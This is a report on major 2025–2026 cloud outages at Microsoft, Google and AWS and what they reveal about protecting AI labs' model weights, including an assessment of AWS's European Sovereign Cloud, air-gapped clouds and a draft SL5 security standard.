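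People's logins behave in much the same way. When Azure's login service failed in September 2020, users who had already signed in were less likely to have problems, according to ZDNet's *Microsoft's Azure AD authentication outage*. Their tokens remained valid for a while. But Microsoft's status dashboards for administrators required a new login, so many of the people who most needed information couldn't see it.

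Recently changed equipment is also vulnerable because it may have no earlier state to fall back on. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) records an incident on 30 September 2026 in which some newly upgraded ExpressRoute gateways could not get their configuration from the control plane. ExpressRoute provides private connections between Azure and a customer's own network. A lab that moves data between clouds over such a connection could lose it even while all its servers keep running.

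### Microsoft 365: a day without email

The Microsoft outage was the largest of the three and the least related to AI clusters. Most Exchange Online users could not reach their email from 16:20 UTC on 12 November 2026 to 16:10 UTC the next day. *Massive Microsoft outage disrupts businesses, government agencies worldwide* (Deutscher, 2026) reported effects in more than 70 countries, including delayed court cases and disruption at hospitals. Morningstar DBRS, a credit rating agency, estimated insured losses at $300 million to $500 million (Financial Express, 2026).

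Microsoft changed its explanation of the outage. On 13 November, it blamed "an earlier network capacity upgrade" and a recent network change, and some reviews of the year still repeated that in December. In its final report, Microsoft (2026) instead blamed a hidden software defect exposed by three otherwise normal conditions: servers out of service for planned maintenance, a shift of traffic from Teams, and the daily peak in North America. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026) dates the final report to 20 November and says it replaces a preliminary version of 15 November.

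The defect was in the gateway servers that receive users' connections. Microsoft had introduced it in July, in a fix for those servers. Under certain loads, parts of a Windows process competed for a shared resource, which used up the server's processor time and memory until the server stopped responding. Microsoft's tests had missed the defect because they used different traffic and mostly older machines, and the defect was worse on newer machines with more processor cores.

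The times in this table come from El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*, and 365Fanatic.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| July | Microsoft starts releasing the faulty fix, which reaches gateways worldwide over several weeks |
| 12 November, 01:07 | A routing problem in the eastern United States makes Teams switch to the gateway that serves Exchange Online |
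| 12 November, 16:20 | North American traffic peaks with nearly 14% of gateway capacity out of service, and servers begin to fail |
| 12 November, 19:20 | Engineers conclude that the problem is missing servers, not a surge in traffic |
| 13 November, 07:20 | A repair removes the faulty change from some of the servers |
| 13 November, 16:10 | The disruption to customers ends |
| 14 November, 04:15 | Microsoft declares the incident resolved |

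Microsoft's traffic system made the failure spread. When a server stopped responding, the system sent its users to healthy servers, which then had more work and failed in turn. At the worst point more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. (El Cronista applies that figure to North America, while earlier reports applied it to the whole gateway.)

Microsoft had divided the gateway into regional partitions to keep an overload in one region from spreading to others. Mynavi News' *Microsoft 365障害、ゲートウェイの80%以上が応答不能に 世界規模に拡大した原因とは* (2026) reports that a separate fault stopped the partitions from working, so the overload spread between regions. The article also reports that Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive recovered sooner than Exchange Online because, unlike Exchange Online, they could switch to a second gateway system.

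Recovery was slow for reasons similar to those in the Google and AWS outages. Restarted servers received all the waiting requests at once and failed again. Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change were little help because this one was more than three months old. Engineers had to take each server out of service, restart it, install a patch, restart it again and return it to use.

### What the AI labs noticed

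News reports listed OpenAI and Anthropic among the affected companies, but the trouble both companies reported was with their Microsoft 365 connectors rather than their clusters. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* describes errors in these connectors, which let people using ChatGPT or Claude search their own Microsoft email, calendars and files. The connectors relied on a Microsoft service that was failing. Nothing in these reports suggests that the models stopped working or that a training run slowed down.

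Microsoft's final report lists more than a dozen affected services, including Exchange Online, Teams and the security products Defender and Purview, but not Azure's virtual machines or Entra ID. The list may be incomplete, but an outage of Azure's virtual machines would have been hard to hide. OpenAI's Azure clusters therefore probably ran as usual during the outage.

The outage could still have made a lab less safe if it used Defender to monitor its employees' computers, because it may have received fewer warnings that day. Microsoft's engineers were also busy. IBTimes UK cites internal memos, first reported by Reuters, that describe more than 11,000 messages across 11 chats and a "fog of war". An intruder who was already inside might have taken advantage of the disruption.

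No one has found signs of such an intruder. Microsoft ruled out an attack, and the US director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said officials had looked closely at that week's outages and reached the same conclusion. Clayton blamed the much larger number of security fixes companies now install, as AI models find flaws faster (Deutscher, 2026, *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*). The Microsoft outage fits that explanation only loosely, because Microsoft had installed the fix that contained the defect months earlier and has not said that the fix repaired a security flaw.

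### How far one change can reach

Most outages are smaller. A tracker run by the company Control Plane counted 18 major outages at AWS, Azure, Google Cloud and Cloudflare from January to 10 November 2026, according to Financial Express. Many had physical causes. Overheating shut down servers in one part of AWS's Northern Virginia region in May, and drone strikes damaged AWS buildings in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March. Some customers reportedly lost data stored only in the two Gulf regions, so a lab has good reason to keep checkpoints in more than one place.

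A power or cooling failure stays in the building or region where it happens. The Google and Microsoft failures spread around the world because the software and data involved were distributed worldwide. The AWS fault in October 2025 was confined to one region, whose DNS record was empty, but shared login functions spread some of its effects elsewhere.

Releasing changes in stages is the usual defence, but it did not prevent either of the worldwide outages. Google and Microsoft both introduced the faulty code this way and saw no problem, because the conditions that triggered the fault came later. Staged releases are much less effective against faults that appear only with an unusual record or heavy load than against faults that appear immediately.

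Microsoft now wants to be able to install urgent security fixes worldwide within an hour of detecting a problem. In a separate incident, one urgent fix took five to six days to reach every system. Faster installation would help a lab whose provider had to fix a vulnerability in its login service or firmware. But it would also give engineers less time to notice a faulty fix, and an intruder who got a malicious change approved could reach the whole fleet sooner.

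### From an outage to the weights

These outages are good evidence that customers' work depends on a component, and that one change to it can affect many customers at once. They don't reveal what data and keys the component handles, so they don't show whether it can read weights.

The table applies this to the components that failed. The last two columns are inferences from how such systems usually work.

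| Component | What its failure stopped | What an intruder in control of it might do | What stands between the intruder and the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Service Control | API requests in every region | Refuse valid requests, or perhaps allow some that it should refuse | Any separate permission checks, and encryption with keys the lab holds |
| DynamoDB's DNS record | Connections to the database in one region | Cut off connections or send them to the wrong place | Programs that check the database's certificate; a lab would not normally keep weights there anyway |
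| EC2's server-lease system | New machines in one region | Block launches, and possibly disturb running machines | The Nitro design, which gives administrative commands no access to a machine's memory |
| Microsoft 365's gateway | Email and related services | Cut off users, and perhaps read their messages | The weights are not in the email system, though descriptions of training methods may be |

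Of these, Service Control deserves the most attention from a lab that uses Google Cloud, because it helps decide which requests to accept. But its crash in June 2025 is weak evidence that an attacker could reach the weights through it, because a program that tries to use a missing value normally stops. The EDK II flaw was more dangerous because an attacker could use it to run code.

Whether an outage is evidence that sabotage would be easy also depends on its cause. A single bad record was enough to cause the Google outage, so anyone allowed to write such records could in principle have caused it on purpose. The AWS outage occurred only because two programs reached particular steps in an unlikely order, which an outside attacker would have had trouble arranging. It is therefore much better evidence that the system was fragile than that it was easy to attack.

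Conversely, a lab can learn almost nothing from a provider's good uptime record about whether someone is copying the lab's data, because spies have every reason to avoid causing an outage. Every service kept running during Storm-0558's 2023 intrusion, which gave the group what the Cyber Safety Review Board called "the espionage equivalent of gold". Entra also kept running while it contained the actor-token flaw.

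The repairs that follow an outage can still weaken security. After its June 2025 outage, Google promised to make Service Control "fail open", so that API requests still go through when one of its checks breaks. This is sensible for quotas, where the worst result is a customer briefly using too much. It would be dangerous for permission checks, because an attacker could bypass a check by crashing it. Google did not specify which checks would fail open, and presumably did not mean permissions, but a customer with valuable model weights should ask. Microsoft made a worse trade-off after its 2021 outage, when it stopped replacing its consumer signing keys.

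A lab can learn more from its own records of the outages than from the providers' reports. For example, if its engineers could not log in to machines in Ohio on the night of 19 October 2025, the lab has found a dependency on Northern Virginia that its diagrams may not show. It can then ask AWS whether the system behind that dependency can only block logins or can also grant them.

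## Separately run clouds: what can be split off and what stays common

A provider can remove hidden dependencies between regions by building a second copy of its cloud. Several have done so for governments and regulated industries, and these clouds are the best evidence of how much a provider can separate.

The AWS European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in Brandenburg, Germany, on 15 January 2026, is one of the best documented separately run clouds. AWS built it for customers who want both their data and the cloud's operators to stay in Europe. Amazon's *AWS launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and announces expansion across Europe* puts the planned investment at more than €7.8 billion.

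### What a partition separates

The sovereign cloud is a partition, which Mogull (2026), in *AWS Launches European Sovereign Cloud*, describes as a complete copy of AWS's software on its own hardware. AWS's *Partitions* explains that every AWS region belongs to exactly one partition, and each partition has its own copy of IAM, the service that checks permissions. Logins don't work across partitions, and neither do AWS's tools for copying files between regions or joining their networks. Besides the main commercial partition, AWS has partitions for China, the US government and US intelligence agencies.

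Ordinary regions are less independent than the sovereign cloud. AWS's *Design approach* lists billing and account management as functions those regions share. Mogull expects programs in the sovereign cloud to keep running during an outage like the one in Northern Virginia in October 2025, which disrupted some logins elsewhere.

According to *Design approach* and AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the sovereign cloud has its own:

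- accounts and permissions, so existing AWS customers have to open a new account;
- billing system;
- DNS, with name servers that use only European domain names;
- root certificate authority, which vouches for the certificates that programs use to confirm they have reached the real service;
- staff, all of them EU residents working in the EU, who control daily operations, support and access to the data centres;
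- security operations centre;
- group of four German companies, which employ the staff and own the equipment.

AWS also claims the cloud could run indefinitely if it lost contact with the rest of the world. The Stack quotes AWS as saying authorised European staff will have a copy of the source code needed to maintain it. They could fix software faults themselves, though they would presumably still depend on Amazon for new servers and spare parts.

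The strongest public evidence that the separation is real is a complaint from an anonymous AWS engineer in the United States. InfoQ's *AWS Launches European Sovereign Cloud amid Questions about U.S. Legal Jurisdiction* (2026) quotes the engineer as saying they can't see anything in the sovereign cloud, even in the service they help develop. AWS has also hired an outside auditor to check the cloud's design and operation, although AWS wrote the criteria.

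### What stays common

AWS's global teams still write the services. Mogull expected missing features to arrive quickly because AWS only had to move existing code into the new partition, test it and release it. A flaw in that code can therefore exist in both the existing cloud and the new partition, although an attacker would have to exploit it separately in each. AWS gives European staff control of operations but does not say whether they review the code in each update before installing it.

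The servers also follow a common design. All of the sovereign cloud's EC2 machines use the Nitro System, and AWS cites the same NCC Group review to support it. The Nitro cards probably run much the same firmware as those in other regions, so a bad release signed by AWS could affect both partitions.

Expertise is harder to duplicate than equipment. The anonymous engineer has to "play telephone" with a colleague in the sovereign cloud to fix a fault there. As with Microsoft's digital escorts, one person understands the problem and another has access to the system. AWS's European staff are probably much better qualified than many of those escorts were, but they may still have to rely on the judgement of the person who wrote the service. AWS says it will carefully design and monitor such consultations. Some internal measurements, such as performance data, also leave the EU so that global teams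 can help.

Amazon owns the whole European cloud business, whereas independent Chinese companies operate AWS's regions in China. Critics of the European cloud worry mainly about the CLOUD Act, a US law that can require American companies to hand over data they hold abroad. AWS says that since it began reporting such disclosures in 2020, it has not given the US government any business or government customer's content stored outside the United States. An American lab with servers in the United States is subject to US law anyway, so this dispute matters less to it than the shared code and firmware.

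### Clouds with no outside connection

A partition can still be connected to the internet, but some military and intelligence work requires a complete air gap. Google sells Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped for this purpose. The system manages its own network addresses, traffic and firewalls on site.

Updates have to enter such a system by a controlled route. Shakudo, a company that sells AI software for these environments, describes a process in which staff vet and sign each update, then carry it in on controlled media. WhiteFiber, a hosting company, lists three options: USB drives with a record of everyone who has handled them, optical discs, and data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction.

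The provider can't push an update across an air gap, so the site's operators have to approve it and bring it in. They can test a release first, or wait to see whether it causes trouble elsewhere. They may still miss a well-hidden flaw. They will usually check the supplier's signature and run tests, but the flawed EDK II firmware would have passed a signature check.

An air gap also doesn't guarantee that intruders stay out. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists digital access to air-gapped networks among the ways to attack an AI lab. For example, an intruder could hide malicious code in an update that the operators bring in themselves.

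### What separation costs

The sovereign cloud opened with about 90 services, compared with more than 200 in AWS's main partition. The missing services included some security tools. Mogull's biggest complaint was the absence of IAM Identity Center, which manages staff logins across many accounts. He expected customers without it to use long-lived access keys, which he calls the biggest source of AWS account compromises. cloudonaut's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud (EUSC)*, a report by customers who opened an account in February 2026, still listed Identity Center as missing.

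In mid-2026, AWS listed Nitro Enclaves and NitroTPM as unsupported in the sovereign cloud, another gap that could matter more to a lab. Customers' machines use both for attestation, so a lab that moved there for better isolation could have lost that safeguard.

Repairs also take longer when the people who wrote a service can't look at it. The anonymous engineer said that problems which would normally take a day or two to fix "can take a month". This is one person's estimate, and it concerns debugging rather than urgent security patches.

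The sovereign cloud is moderately more expensive. tecRacer's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud (ESC)* (2026) found that common services cost about 15% more than in AWS's Frankfurt region. Futurum's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud Debuts with Independent EU Infrastructure* reports AWS's own estimate as 10–15%. european.cloud found slightly lower prices than in Frankfurt and couldn't explain why. Currency may be the reason, because AWS charges euros in the sovereign cloud and dollars in Frankfurt. tecRacer lists one small server at €36.26 (then worth $42.19) in the sovereign cloud and $36.74 in Frankfurt.

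None of these comparisons includes a large AI cluster. AWS can also spread the cost of the sovereign cloud's staff and systems over many customers, while a lab with its own control plane would have to pay for all of it.

Staff would be a large part of that cost. A week has 168 hours, so filling one post around the clock takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five with holidays and illness. If a separate cluster needed specialists in 20 services on duty at all times, it would need about 100 people to do work that an existing team already does for the main cloud. (The number of services is only an illustration.)

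A lab with a separately run training cluster would also have to pay for more spares, because the cluster couldn't borrow servers from the provider's general pool when many of its own failed. The sovereign cloud has a similar problem because it has only one region, and Mogull advised customers not to put critical applications there unless they could accept some downtime.

### What a training cluster would need

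A lab could ask for a partition of its own, with separate copies of the login service, key management and EC2 control plane. AWS's standard products don't provide this much separation. Its Dedicated Local Zones, for example, reserve equipment for one customer at a site the customer chooses, but AWS operates them as an extension of an existing region, so they probably still depend on that region's control plane.

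The most detailed public proposal, which goes much further than a partition, comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group working out how AI labs could reach RAND's highest security level. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. According to *SL5 Control Catalog*, the proposal starts from IL6, the US Defense Department's standard for cloud providers that handle secret information.

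The draft places all work on the most valuable models inside an air-gapped network. The machines that handle the weights sit in more isolated areas within it, called Weight Enclaves. As in RAND's stricter levels, hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave. The draft doesn't specifically prohibit sharing a provider's control plane, but its ban on outside connections has much the same effect, because a control plane that also served other customers couldn't reach the servers.

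The right-hand column below is an inference from what is public about the two labs' clusters.

| Draft requirement | What it would change |
|---|---|
| No connection to outside networks | The login service, control plane, key service and update system would all need copies inside |
| Each Weight Enclave in a single facility, with no direct network link to another | One training run could not spread over Microsoft's Wisconsin and Atlanta sites as it can now |
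| Only tested and signed code on machines with weights | Researchers could not type and run code there interactively |
| Encryption on the links between accelerators | NVLink and NeuronLink would need it built into the hardware |
| Constant escort for anyone without the highest clearance | The provider's ordinary technicians could not work alone |

The single-facility rule may be the hardest for labs to accept. Large transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, that sites doing reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) could exchange their results this way once a day. Two sites that normally combined results every ten seconds would do so 8,640 times a day, so a single daily exchange would require a very different training method. The draft leaves open whether encrypted long-distance links could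 be safe enough.

The escort rule would also be expensive. If each of the 85 daily repairs assumed for a cluster of Rainier's size took an hour and needed its own escort, escorting would take nearly eleven eight-hour shifts a day. The escorts would need the highest level of vetting.

Even under this proposal, the accelerators would accept only firmware that their manufacturer had signed, so a lab using Nvidia's chips would still depend on Nvidia's code and signing keys. The draft asks labs to test a sample of chips before accepting them and to negotiate security features while the chips are still in design. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor for some of their protection and that commercial designs do not cover physical attacks.

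### Whether a lab should want it

Separation works best against failures that spread through a running service. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that an intruder in an AI cluster's management systems could spread across the whole cluster. Running a separate copy of those systems at least keeps an intruder in another customer's cloud from reaching them. Mollema thought that national clouds with their own signing keys were probably safe from the actor-token flaw. A separate copy of Google's Service Control, with its own database, would probably not have received the bad record of June 2025.

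An air gap does much less against a flaw in common code, and it can leave that flaw in place for longer. F5's *AI security for air-gapped networks* notes that many security tools need a connection to receive updates and information about new attacks. F5 sells products for such networks, but the problem is real. A dishonest technician could still exploit an unpatched server behind an air gap.

A small operating team gives an attacker fewer people to bribe or trick, and a lab can vet them more carefully. But each member has more power, and fewer colleagues are available to notice a mistake or take over during a long outage. A control plane with one customer also gets less testing from everyday use than one with thousands, so that customer may be the first to encounter a fault.

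For most of a lab's work, the drawbacks of a separately run cloud probably outweigh the benefits, since ordinary criminals are more likely to steal an employee's login than to break into AWS's control plane. A separate cloud is much easier to justify for a model that a government would spend years trying to steal. Thiergart and colleagues are addressing that situation, which they expect to arise as AI systems take over AI research.

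No lab appears to have reached SL5. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, says that current best practices at frontier labs fall short of it. The task force wants to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. Security chiefs at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to its draft, though they don't necessarily endorse all of it. Standards for lower levels are also in preparation. The agenda for NIST's July workshop (NIST, 2026) included talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and a US government framework for AI data centres.

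A lab could have an unannounced cluster that is managed separately but falls short of SL5. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said it has one, and the public descriptions of Rainier and the GB300 cluster don't suggest that either lab does.
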